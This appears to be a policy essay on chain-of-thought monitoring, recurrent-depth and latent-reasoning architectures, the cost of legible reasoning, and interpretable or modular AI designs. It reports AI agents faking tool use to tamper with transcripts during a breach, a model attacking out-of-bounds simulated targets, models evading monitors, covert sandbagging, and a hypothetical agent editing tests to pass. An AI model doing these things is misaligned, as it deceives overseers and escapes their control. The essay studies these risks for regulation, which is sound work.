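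These figures have limitations. AISI warned in September that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its time horizon. Solving competition maths problems is also very different from running a cyberattack. In the controllability tests, the models were following explicit instructions to shape their reasoning, and AISI has no data on how often they do this in ordinary use. Even recent models struggle to keep doing it when the reasoning runs to tens of thousands of words.

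OpenAI's November study traced models' ability to work without a chain of thought partly to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Researchers measure progress in pretraining by perplexity, which is a model's uncertainty about the next token. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Models with lower perplexity could do more without a chain of thought, and some architecture changes had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase controllability. OpenAI called both proxies imperfect but concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent.

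The link between a model's perplexity and what it can do without writing out its reasoning complicates efforts to protect readable reasoning by law. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) gathers further evidence for the link and asks every leading developer to publish how the two are related in its models. Lower perplexity is one of the main goals of ordinary AI development, and a rule against recurrent depth or other opaque architectures would not stop developers from pursuing it. A developer could therefore obey such a rule and still release a less monitorable model each year.

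It is disputed how much of Astra's decline comes from intelligence alone. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on the chain of thought in training, and quite confident that architecture changes don't explain the rise in controllability. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* accepts that capability explains much of the decline, but not all of it. By its estimate, Astra's general ability would imply a time horizon of five to nine minutes, not thirty. The essay also notes that reinforcement learning reduced controllability in OpenAI's March work, but that controllability rose during Astra's reinforcement learning.

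The dispute matters because a law can influence a design choice more than a by-product of intelligence. If recurrent depth or some flaw in training caused much of the decline, developers could reverse it, and a penalty might persuade them to. There is some evidence that the decline is reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) reports that extra training improved monitorability in three models whose reasoning had deteriorated.

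Recent models can sometimes evade monitoring when testers tell them to. Brodsky (2026) reports in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* that this is particularly true when the reasoning is the main clue that something is wrong. However, OpenAI found no sign that Astra could disguise reasoning it needed for a hard task as unrelated text. The company infers that the risk may be largely confined to harmful tasks that need no written reasoning. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* objects that a plotter can keep a useful notebook of train times and prices without writing down what they are for. This seems right, because a model may need to write to carry out a plan without having to include the part that reveals it.

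In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), described the company's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring as "progressively diminishing". The company is looking into alternatives, including methods for reading a model's activations.

### The lesson of the Hugging Face breach

Tests can't show whether monitoring would work in a real emergency. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the closest thing to direct evidence. OpenAI estimates that its current monitor would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach, leaving ample time to shut down the agents. This is good evidence that the agents' records contained usable warnings, but weaker evidence about the chain of thought. The system OpenAI now uses for Astra reads a model's actions as well as its reasoning, and agents breaking into another company's servers take many suspicious actions. The estimate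 doesn't show how much the reasoning would have added. Warnings are also easier to recognise after the event than among thousands of harmless oddities.

OpenAI responded by extending its monitoring to everything Astra does with tools inside the company, including during training and testing. The monitoring system can page staff, who can stop the work. OpenAI also paused any work that did not meet the new requirements.

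### What safety teams, regulators and courts need

Safety teams have the most modest needs, and current models serve them best. They want a warning in time to act, even if it doesn't explain everything the model did. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes monitoring as a way to detect mistakes, unauthorised actions and unapproved strategies. A safety team can combine the reasoning with the actions, and for the most destructive behaviour the actions alone are often sufficient evidence.

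A model's chain of thought adds the most information when its actions are ambiguous. If a model does badly on a safety research task, its actions may not show whether it failed or held back on purpose. OpenAI says it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra holding back covertly, so the chain of thought has become weakest in the cases where a safety team has the least other evidence.

A high test score also doesn't guarantee that a monitor will be useful in practice. Suppose agents carry out 50,000 tasks and seriously misbehave in 50 of them. A monitor that catches 90% of the misbehaviour and clears 99% of the honest work would score 0.89 on OpenAI's measure. It would correctly flag 45 tasks and wrongly flag about 500, so someone would have to review about a dozen reports to find each real problem. A large developer may be able to manage that, but a small business running its own agents could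 soon start ignoring the alerts.

A regulator needs to compare models and notice when one becomes harder to monitor. The evidence is fairly encouraging, because OpenAI detected Astra's decline in tests before release and published the result. But the size of the decline depends on the method of comparison. At a medium thinking effort, Astra does worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on almost every test, mainly because it writes so much less. If the regulator compares chains of thought of equal length, much of the gap disappears. Both comparisons are valid, but a developer allowed to choose would have an obvious reason to prefer the second, which shows a smaller decline.

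Some improvements are also misleading. Monitors that saw only actions did better with Astra than with its predecessor, partly because Astra hid what it had done less skillfully on one test. OpenAI found this by reading individual cases. A regulator that received only the scores would have recorded the improvement as progress.

Outside testers do not yet have the access they need to check such results. AISI had limited time with Astra and could not finish its monitorability tests on longer agent tasks, so it made no claim about how monitorable the model was overall. On long simulated cyber tasks, up to 80% of the summaries of Astra's reasoning were missing. Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's chains of thought, so on one measure it had to compare Astra with the older GPT-5.5.

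Courts need the most from a chain of thought because they have to decide why one system did one thing on one occasion, and average performance over thousands of tests can't settle that. A chain of thought can be powerful evidence if it contains an incriminating plan that the agent then carried out, but the absence of such a plan is much weaker evidence of innocence.

Suppose a court thinks there is a 50% chance that an applicant's sex influenced an AI system's decision to refuse a loan. Suppose also that the system mentions such an influence 25% of the time when it exists, the rate at which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used in Chen and colleagues' study, and never mentions one that doesn't exist. If the applicant's sex doesn't appear in the reasoning, the probability falls only to 43%. If the system mentioned the influence 95% of the time, the probability would fall to about 5%.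 METR's results suggest that a court might get close to 5% for influences that require a lot of reasoning, but an applicant's sex is unlikely to be one of them.

Even an explicit statement can mislead. OpenAI's monitor flagged some of GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning as suspicious because the model had tried a shortcut and then removed it. A lawyer could quote the same lines as proof of intent. In AISI's simulated security exercises, Astra often considered whether a target was out of bounds and attacked it anyway, which looks damning. But it also often wrote that the exercise might be simulated, and AISI couldn't tell how far that belief affected its actions. A court would face the same problem if an agent damaged a real company's systems after writing that it thought they were fake.

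Investigators can sometimes learn more by questioning the model afterwards. In the December 2025 tests, OpenAI asked models follow-up questions, such as whether they had used a hint, while the models still had access to their original reasoning. This helped monitors more when they could read the reasoning behind the replies than when they saw only the replies. To use this method, a court would need the developer to preserve the model and the full record, since a summary or a written answer would lose much of the benefit.

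For now, a court should treat a chain of thought like a witness's notes, which may be incomplete. If Eva Gruber's heating agent had written that switching off the frost protection would meet its target, she would have strong evidence. But the manufacturer should still have to produce the sensor's log if the agent had written that the sensor read 12°C.

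## What does readable reasoning cost in capability and money?

A legal penalty on opacity has to outweigh *g*, the extra profit that a developer expects from an opaque design. The earlier examples assumed that *g* was $200 million. No leading developer appears to have published its own figure, but researchers have measured some of what goes into it, with widely varying results. For recurrent depth, the technique at the centre of the dispute over OpenAI's Astra model, a carefully matched comparison found that training needed about 7% to 18% less computing power, while press coverage has mentioned reductions of 50% to 90%.

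### What a developer gives up

The monitorability tax is the capability, speed or money that a developer gives up to keep a system monitorable. A reasoning model generates its chain of thought one token at a time, so a longer chain costs more and takes longer. The developer may also lose accuracy if it trains a model to show its work clearly, and it gives up any gains from architectures it avoids to keep the system monitorable.

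Reading the reasoning also costs money. OpenAI monitors all the work that Astra does with tools for outside customers, and says this comes at "significant compute cost". The developer of an opaque model would still need to monitor the model's actions, so only part of this expense comes from reading the reasoning.

Some of the tax falls on customers. Pachocki writes that OpenAI hid the chain of thought of its first reasoning model from users mainly to avoid pressure to make the text presentable. It also wanted to prevent distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's output. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...* (Kahn, 2026) points out that moving reasoning out of the text also makes distillation harder. That adds a little to *g*, though less for a company that already hides its chains of thought.

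### How latent reasoning works

In an ordinary Transformer, the list of numbers that the top layer produces can return to the bottom layer only as a written token, which preserves very little of the list's information. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, one token carries at most about 17 bits (log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6), while a list of 4,000 numbers stored at 16 bits each takes up 64,000 bits.

*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method called Coconut that removes this bottleneck. The model feeds the list of numbers straight back in as its next input several times, then returns to words for the answer. The researchers trained the model by starting with solutions written in English and gradually replacing the written steps with these "continuous thoughts".

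"Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space" tested Coconut, a method that has a model reason in lists of numbers instead of words, on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Coconut got 97.0% right on logic puzzles that required searching through a web of relationships, against 77.5% for written reasoning, but 34.1% on school maths problems, against 42.9%. It took about a third as many steps as written reasoning on both. The paper's explanation for the puzzle result is that a list of numbers can keep several possible next moves open, while a word commits the model to one.

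Coconut is slow to train because each continuous thought depends on the one before, so the computer can't process a whole example at once. Researchers have kept looking for better versions. The AI educator Sebastian Raschka describes one from August 2026, the full-bandwidth transformer, which still writes words but also passes its final list of numbers to the next token. In a model with a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), this shortened the written reasoning on maths problems without reducing accuracy. The reasoning was no longer shorter after further training to follow instructions, and the researchers didn't test whether adding layers would have worked as well.

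### How recurrent depth works

Recurrent depth, also known as looping, is a smaller change. The model runs some of its layers again, then chooses the next word in the usual way. Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model released in July 2026, has 22 layers. It feeds the output of the last layer back into the first and runs all 22 again, so each token passes through 44 layers in total.

Running 22 layers twice takes no less computation than running 44 separate layers. As Raschka explains, looping mainly saves memory, because the model has to store only 22 layers' worth of parameters. It doesn't reduce the memory that holds earlier tokens' intermediate results. Nanbeige's developers tried sharing those results between the two passes, but the model performed worse. Adding a third pass improved performance only slightly and made training slower and less stable.

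Other designs loop much more. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping et al., 2025) describes a model of 3.5 billion parameters with two opening layers, four that loop and two closing layers. The number of loops varied during training so that whoever ran the model could choose it. With 32 loops, each token goes through 2 + (4 × 32) + 2 = 132 layers. Performance on a test of common sense levelled off after about eight loops, but maths and coding continued to improve. At best, the model improved until it used as much computation as an ordinary model with 50 billion parameters.

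Another 2025 study that Raschka summarises found that looping barely changed how much a model could memorise but made it better at multi-step maths problems. Looping therefore helps most with the kind of work a model would otherwise do in writing, which is unfortunate for monitoring.

### How much does looping save?

Kahn reports that looped models can match standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power, but doesn't name the studies behind the figure. *SMELT*, a September 2026 paper that Raschka also summarises, is more informative because it compares looped and ordinary models matched on computation per token, number of parameters and memory for earlier tokens. The largest models had 54 billion parameters outside the layers that handle vocabulary. Using curves fitted to the results, the paper estimates that a looped model needs 6.8% to 18% less training compute to predict text equally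 well.

The difference matters a great deal for a penalty. Suppose a training run costs $1 billion, all of it for computing power, and a regulator can impose the $900 million fine from the earlier example:

| Saving from looping | Value on a $1 billion run | Chance of the fine needed to outweigh it |
|---|---|---|
| 6.8% | $68 million | 8% |
| 18% | $180 million | 20% |
| 50% | $500 million | 56% |
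| 90% | $900 million | 100% |

A moderately competent regulator could deter looping if the *SMELT* figures are right, but if Kahn's higher figure is right, even a fine that was sure to be imposed would only match the saving. The *SMELT* range is more credible, but it may understate *g*, because a developer would probably spend the saving on a better model, which could earn far more than the saved computing power was worth, and it would save again on its next run.

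### Counting the steps between words

One way to compare these designs is by their opaque serial depth, the number of steps a model can take in a row without producing readable text. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate it by treating everything a system computes as one large circuit, marking the points where the system produces readable text, and finding the longest path between those points.

In a simplified example where each pass through a layer counts as one step, a model with 100 layers takes 100 steps between words. If 50 of those layers run eight times each, the model takes 50 + (50 × 8) = 450 steps.

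The full measure also counts the steps inside each layer. For a standard Transformer, Sheffield and colleagues give an approximate formula, in which *D* is the number of activations per token and *T* is the length of the text:

depth ≈ layers × (4⌈log₂ *D*⌉ + ⌈log₂ *T*⌉ + 17)

With 16,384 activations and a text of 131,072 tokens, each layer adds (4 × 14) + 17 + 17 = 90 steps.

| Hypothetical design | Layer passes without readable text | Opaque serial depth |
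|---|---|---|
| 100 ordinary layers | 100 | 9,000 |
| 50 layers, all run twice | 100 | 9,000 |
| 100 layers, 50 of them run eight times | 450 | 40,500 |
| 100 layers, with 1,000 continuous thoughts in a row | 100,000 | 9 million |

For comparison, among open models that write out a chain of thought, Sheffield and colleagues found none with a depth above 17,000. Depth in these models has hardly grown in recent years. Developers have instead given them more steps by letting them write longer chains of thought.

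Running the 50 layers twice gives the same depth as 100 ordinary layers with half as many stored parameters. A law that capped depth could therefore leave developers some of the benefit of looping, whereas a ban on looping would remove it without making the model's reasoning any more visible. The cap would have to apply to the model as people run it, because a developer of a model like Geiping's could otherwise show an assessor a version with two loops and sell one with 64.

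The measure also depends on what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, drafts a block of text at once and then revises it in up to 48 rounds. According to *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), its depth is 1.1 times that of a comparable Gemma 4 model if people can understand the intermediate drafts, and roughly 48 times in the worst case if they can't. The model usually stops after 12 to 16 rounds, however.

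A fixed legal cap on depth might also wrongly catch some models, such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. That model has a high depth for its number of layers, which Sheffield and colleagues attribute to a flaw in their definition of depth. It runs some long sequences of very light computation, which add many steps but little thinking.

### The Astra dispute

On 1 September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in Astra, its forthcoming flagship model, citing an anonymous person with knowledge of the model's development. The article said that the technique improved performance and would make Astra and models like it reveal less of their thinking. The larger worry, inside OpenAI and elsewhere, was that other developers would adopt the technique and push it much further. The article did not present its use in Astra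 itself as necessarily a serious problem.

AI safety researchers reacted within hours. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, wrote that this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* collects his reasons. The investigators had relied heavily on the agents' chains of thought, and the agents had already tried to tamper with their transcripts by faking tool use. Agents that could reason at length without writing their reasoning down might have constructed a detailed false story that nobody could disprove. Greenblatt acknowledged that Astra's looping seemed limited, and said he was most concerned that OpenAI would scale it up.

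Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be breaking one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn the move was "potentially reckless". Marcus (2026) warned in *Red Alert* that such techniques could make monitoring difficult or impossible.

About four hours after the story appeared, Pachocki replied that the depth of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He said he wanted to prevent confused reporting from setting off a "race into unmonitorability". He added that monitoring was getting harder, but for reasons that didn't depend on architecture.

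The clarification calmed some critics. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had called the report "very bad if true" but called the clarification "great news". Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind wasn't too worried about a model with twice GPT-4's effective layers, but feared that developers would gradually move to many more loops. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI argued that readable chains of thought had always been too fragile to serve as a long-term safeguard. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that this was no reason to break something useful before a replacement existed.

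Much of the argument ran together what OpenAI had confirmed and what others had reported or inferred:

| Claim about Astra | What is known |
|---|---|
| It uses recurrent depth | The Information reported it, and Pachocki's statement neither confirmed nor denied it |
| Its depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's | Pachocki said so, but outsiders can't check |
| It is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI confirmed it in the system card |
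| Looping caused much of the decline | OpenAI denies it, and outside researchers disagree |

Kahn goes a little further on the first claim. He reports that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the reasoning legible, which would confirm it. But Raschka considers looping highly likely but unconfirmed, and notes that Pachocki's words would also fit a model with twice as many ordinary layers. The system card's section on Astra's training doesn't mention looping.

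"Within a factor of two" is reassuring about the worst case because, as Hashim explains, a model with so little depth still has to write down much of its reasoning. But Sheffield and colleagues estimate that doubling the depth equals years of growth in ordinary models, and they think the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant cause of Astra's decline. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's depth, so outsiders can't work out an actual depth from Pachocki's ratio. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking architecture on monitorability* asks companies to let independent evaluators verify such figures.

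Raschka doubts that looping explains either Astra's strength or the decline, and suspects that better training methods and data were mostly responsible. If he is right about its strength, OpenAI could give up looping without losing much capability, but if he is also right about the decline, doing so would do little to make monitoring easier.

OpenAI has pledged to accept no further loss of monitorability "beyond a limit", but only until it finds new ways to demonstrate alignment. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* notes that the company didn't say how it might define the limit.

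### Paying for a more readable model

A developer can also make reasoning more monitorable without changing the architecture, by running a smaller model for longer in place of a large one that thinks briefly. In its December 2025 study, OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining compute ranged over two orders of magnitude, gave them all the same kind of reinforcement learning, and compared them at equal scores on maths, science and coding tests. The smaller models were more monitorable, but the developer must pay for the extra computing power they need to match a large model's score. If the developer spent that extra computing power on letting the large model think longer, it would get slightly more capability than from the smaller model, but much less monitorability.

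OpenAI's comparison left out waiting time, which could be a bigger drawback than the extra computing. Suppose a large model solves a problem in 2,000 tokens at 100 tokens a second. A smaller model needs 12,000 tokens, but it uses a quarter of the computing power per token and writes twice as fast. The developer pays 50% more for computing, and the customer waits 60 seconds instead of 20. The longer wait hardly matters for an agent that works overnight, but it could make a voice assistant unusable. OpenAI also trained each model only once, and one medium-sized model didn't fit the trend, so the size of the tax is uncertain.

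Training a model to be easy to check can also limit its accuracy. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner and colleagues (2024) had a strong model write solutions to school maths problems and a much weaker one judge them. In some rounds, the strong model was rewarded for correct solutions that convinced the judge. In others, it was rewarded for convincing wrong solutions, which taught the judge to spot tricks. As training went on, people found the correct solutions easier to check in limited time. Training that rewarded only correct answers gave the highest accuracy but made the solutions harder to check. The model trained to be checkable gained only about half as much accuracy, a loss Kirchner and colleagues called the legibility tax.

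That is the largest accuracy loss measured for readability, but it probably doesn't apply to chains of thought. Kirchner and colleagues trained the solutions that a model presents to its readers. A developer who applied the same pressure to a model's private reasoning would be grading the chain of thought, which is one of the practices that could make it unreliable. Leaving the chain of thought alone avoids both the accuracy loss and this risk. If it has already become uninformative, a developer could use the extra training that Bakker and Anwar propose, which rewards reasoning that helps predict the model's output and doesn't use a monitor as the judge. The cost of this training and its effect on a frontier model's capability are still unknown.

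### Where the tax is small and where it may be large

For much current work, the tax is close to zero. Developers already let models write out their reasoning because it makes the models more capable, so the only extra expense is having it read. They can limit follow-up questions about a model's reasoning to cases where something looks wrong. A moderate cap on depth would still allow designs like the one with 50 layers that run twice. Giving up deeper looping would reduce performance only slightly on questions that depend mainly on stored knowledge.

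The tax is likely to be larger for agents that write tens of thousands of tokens per task, for products that have to respond instantly, and for problems that involve a lot of searching, where Coconut did best. It could be largest for groups of agents that work together. Alex Mallen, another researcher quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, expects such agents to exchange lists of numbers instead of words if developers continue down this path, because it is more efficient.

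Nobody has published a measurement of that last gain in a frontier model. Tomek Korbak, then at OpenAI, wrote during the Astra dispute that no frontier company had yet trained a recurrent or otherwise unmonitorable language model at full scale, and that he hoped none ever would. The measured savings therefore come from modest designs, while a penalty would matter most for designs whose savings nobody has measured. Training difficulties may keep the gain small for now, as Nanbeige's unstable third pass suggests, but a breakthrough could change that quickly.

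### Why a small tax can still decide a race

A developer may gain much more from opacity than the technical saving, because even a slightly better product can take customers from a competitor. Suppose two companies each earn $500 million a year with legible models. If one switches to a slightly cheaper and better opaque design, it wins customers from the other and earns $600 million, while the other's earnings fall to $400 million. If both switch, neither takes customers from the other, and each earns $510 million.

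Each company is better off switching to opaque reasoning whatever its rival does. It gains $100 million if the rival's reasoning stays legible and $110 million if the rival switches too. But if both switch, each ends up only $10 million better off than before, and no one can read their models' reasoning. An expected penalty of more than $110 million for each company would keep both from switching, at a cost of $10 million each. The penalty must be much larger than that cost because the companies are competing. It must also apply to both, because a company that faced it alone would lose customers to its rival.

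Monitorability also has some private value, which reduces *g*. Developers read chains of thought to find out what went wrong in training, and customers may refuse agents that nobody can supervise. Pachocki expects AI progress to be increasingly "bottlenecked by confidence in monitoring", and his colleague Micah Carroll expects the same for responsible developers quite soon. If they are right, a company that gave up readable reasoning might have to slow down. But the company would bear only part of the harm from an agent that escaped its control, so *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* concludes that developers will by default sacrifice too much monitorability.

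The cost also depends on timing. Mallen warns that once agents rely on communicating without words, switching back to natural language would be hugely expensive. A developer that had built its products, training methods and tools around such a design would have to replace them, while one that had never used it would give up only a possible gain. The same penalty would therefore be more likely to work before companies adopt opaque designs than after.

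## Could the law favour modular or interpretable systems instead?

A penalty on opacity could also push developers toward alternatives to written reasoning, such as models whose internal parts people can understand, or systems split into components that send each other readable messages. For decisions based on a table of meaningful facts, such as credit scoring, interpretable models often predict as well as opaque ones, so a law could reasonably demand them. This argument is weaker for language models, because the largest one built around named concepts appears to have 8 billion parameters and solves about half of a standard set of school maths problems. Modular systems are practical today, but an overseer who reads their messages faces many of the same problems as one who reads a chain of thought.

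### When a simple model is just as good

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that organisations making high-stakes decisions should use models that are interpretable from the start. A separate explanation can't match a black box perfectly, because if it did, it could replace the black box. If it matches 90% of the time, it is wrong in a tenth of cases, and the person affected doesn't know whether theirs is one of them.

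Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. The CORELS algorithm produced a three-rule model that was about as accurate on data from Broward County, Florida. The model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. A longer form is also more likely to contain mistakes. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

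COMPAS is mostly a case of secrecy, since Rudin thinks people could interpret it if the company published it. A 2018 credit-scoring competition is better evidence about technical opacity. The organisers asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it, but interpretable models performed equally well.

Rudin's explanation for such results is that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. The Rashomon set contains every model whose error is within a small margin, ε, of the best model's:

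error(model) ≤ error(best model) + ε

With limited data, this set can be large. For example, if a model is right about 80% of 1,000 test cases, chance alone makes that figure uncertain by about 1.3 percentage points, so we may be unable to tell whether a model that scores 79.5% is really worse. The larger and more varied the set, the more likely it is to include a simple model. Rudin sees this as a reason to expect good simple models, but does not claim that one exists for every problem.

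The argument works best for structured data with meaningful features, such as age or the number of missed payments. Images are harder because a single pixel means little, but Rudin describes networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of it with parts of training images and are roughly as accurate as the black-box networks they were based on. Many different networks can also predict text equally well, but they may all be complex, because a model that writes software and answers medical questions has to store far more than three rules.

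### Tracing circuits in sparse language models

Researchers have instead tried to make language models easier to separate into parts. In an ordinary network, almost every unit in one layer influences almost every unit in the next, through numbers called weights. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models at OpenAI with most of these connections removed. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, gradually keeping fewer until the sparsest models had about one nonzero weight in 1,000.

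The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close a piece of text. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or group of connected parts, that could do the task with every other part fixed at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

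The quotation-mark circuit has 12 parts and 9 connections. One part detects the opening mark and another records whether it is single or double. A later part copies the type from the opening mark. Another circuit tracks whether a list sits inside another list by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the text so far. The researchers predicted that a long list would dilute this average and cause a mistake. It did, and long lists caused the same mistake in ordinary models of similar ability.

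Sparse models can be understood in impressive detail, but they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of similar capability. At that rate, matching a $1 billion training run would cost between $100 billion and $1 trillion, so a $900 million fine would not make a developer switch. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues think it will be infeasible to train frontier models this way, but they hope to reach the level of GPT-3, a model from 2020. Each of the three circuits they studied also took about a day to interpret by hand, and more complex behaviour would involve far larger circuits.

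*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends this work by looking for an explanation of each weight. It finds explanations for a substantial fraction of the remaining weights in sparse models, but for far fewer weights in ordinary models. The same weight can also do different things in different circuits, so an explanation that works for one task may not work for another.

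### Building a model around named concepts

A cheaper approach leaves most of the network alone and makes its last stage interpretable. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe Steerling-8B, a model from the company Guide Labs. They first labelled more than a trillion tokens of training text with over 33,000 concepts, covering such things as subject matter and tone. Just before the model chooses a word, it has to express its internal state as a sum of named concepts, unnamed concepts it discovered in training, and a remainder. The score for each possible word therefore splits exactly into three parts:

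score = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

A user can see which concepts raised a word's score, and can turn a concept up or down. According to Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), this control can replace thousands of safety training examples.

After the model was trained to follow instructions, concepts accounted for 89% of the scores on average. That figure includes unnamed concepts, so it can be high even when named concepts contribute little. If a word scores 6.0, with 3.5 from named concepts, 1.9 from unnamed ones and 0.6 from the remainder, the concept share is 90%. The share is also 90% if named concepts contribute only 0.5 and unnamed ones 4.9.

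A concept's name may also be incomplete. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept called "sports" that also carries information about gender. That label could mislead a court looking for sex discrimination, much as the thyroid diagnoses would have misled a reader. The network that activates the concepts is also still opaque, and Madsen and colleagues do not claim that people can understand the whole model. If the billing agent edited a test file, the active concepts might be software testing and accounting whether it was fixing the test or cheating.

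The overhead looks much more manageable than that of sparse models. The concept module makes up about 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters and would fall below 1% in a frontier model. In smaller models trained with widely varying amounts of computing power, adding the module only slightly changed how performance improved with scale, and interpretability measures improved.

Steerling-8B's results are further behind. Before instruction training, it averaged 51.6% on seven tests, while six older open models of similar size averaged 57.8%. Those models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power, which probably explains some of the gap. After instruction training, it averaged 33.6% on a different set of tests, against 55.4% for Meta's Llama 3 8B. On school maths problems, Steerling-8B scored 49% and Llama 3 8B scored 78%.

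Other concept-based and similar designs are much smaller. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) reports a "modest interpretability tax" for a GPT-2-scale design, and *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) compares language models of about 5 to 10 million parameters.

| Design | Scale reached | What people can trace | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse models | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | Complete circuits for simple tasks | 100 to 1,000 times the computing power |
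| Parity bottleneck | GPT-2 | Features used inside the model | Some loss of performance |
| Steerling-8B | 8 billion parameters | Concepts behind each word | The rest of the network stays opaque |

### Could a law demand an interpretable model?

Rudin suggests banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. This rule would suit credit scores and predictions of reoffending, where *g*, the extra profit from opacity, comes mostly from keeping the model secret. It also avoids the problem that Blattner, Nelson and Spiess identified with requiring simple models, because it allows a complex model that performs better. Rudin warns that applying the rule too broadly could discourage companies from developing useful systems.

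The rule would currently have no effect on frontier language models, because no interpretable model performs as well. Steerling-8B, an interpretable model, struggles with school maths, while Astra can solve competition problems without writing out its reasoning. A stricter law that required interpretability regardless of performance would effectively ban frontier models.

Rudin also proposes a weaker rule that would require a company introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. A frontier developer could do this at a small scale. Spending 1% of a $1 billion training budget on matched pairs of ordinary and interpretable models would cost $10 million, and the public would learn how large the gap in accuracy was. However, the developer would have little reason to make the interpretable models good, so an independent party would need to check the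 comparison.

### Dividing the work among components

Developers can make a system modular without making any single model interpretable. Suppose the company with the faulty billing program uses three agents. A planner reads the bug report and writes instructions, a coder edits the program, and a tester runs the tests and reports the results. They communicate only in English, and the coder has no access to the test files.

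An overseer can now see which agent made each decision and compare the planner's instructions with what the coder did. The restriction on access helps even more. A single agent could change the expected total in a test without writing anything about it, but the coder in the divided system has to send a request, such as "Please change the expected total in test 17 from $104.10 to $104.09." It has to do this even though the reasoning behind the change is easy, and the overseer can refuse the request until someone has checked the sum.

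But if the coder is opaque, the overseer sees the request but not the motive. The coder might add that a new rounding rule has made the old total out of date, which is readable and plausible but may be false. This resembles Astra's habit of describing a workaround as ordinary code cleanup. Splitting up the system creates more places to check, but somebody still has to check claims against the evidence.

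The benefit mostly disappears if the agents exchange internal states instead of words. The hypothetical model described earlier has 100 ordinary layers and an opaque serial depth of 9,000 steps. If several copies write to each other in readable text, the depth stays at 9,000. If 20 copies in a chain pass lists of numbers instead, the depth reaches 180,000, even though a diagram of the system would still show 20 separate components.

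A law would have to define "modular" carefully. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) includes mixture-of-experts models in its survey of modular designs. These models contain many sub-networks, and a router chooses a few of them to process each token. An observer can trace which sub-networks the router chose, but they pass activations to the next layer, not messages that people can read. Many large models already work this way, so a law that rewarded modularity in general would reward their developers without requiring any change.

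The survey's definition of built-in interpretability suggests a better test. The interpretable part has to lie on the path of the computation, so that changing it changes the output. An inspector could alter the planner's message and check whether the coder's behaviour changes. If it doesn't, the message probably wasn't guiding the coder.

### Does a regulator need to see inside at all?

*The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) argues that understanding how a model works is neither necessary nor sufficient for authorising its use. It isn't necessary when people can check the output independently, as when a computer verifies a mathematical proof without anyone knowing how the model found it. It isn't sufficient because a model that people understand perfectly could still do harm if nobody monitored it or took responsibility for it.

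Konrad and colleagues compare AI with surgery, where hospitals rely on exams, supervised practice, records of outcomes, liability and the power to withdraw a licence, rather than on a theory of the surgeon's brain. They want regulators to authorise each use of AI in a similar way, because the same model can be good at one task and bad at a closely related one. In an experiment they cite, consultants who used AI did better on many tasks but were 19 percentage points less likely to solve one that was beyond the AI's abilities.

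Under their proposal, an authorised use needs a defined scope, independent checks, monitoring, an accountable party, a way to appeal and a procedure for withdrawal. Each scores 1 if present and 0 if absent, and the lowest score is the overall result, so a hospital with excellent interpretability research but no monitoring plan would score zero. They point out that the documents for only 62 of 692 AI medical devices approved in the United States included a forward-looking study of performance after release.

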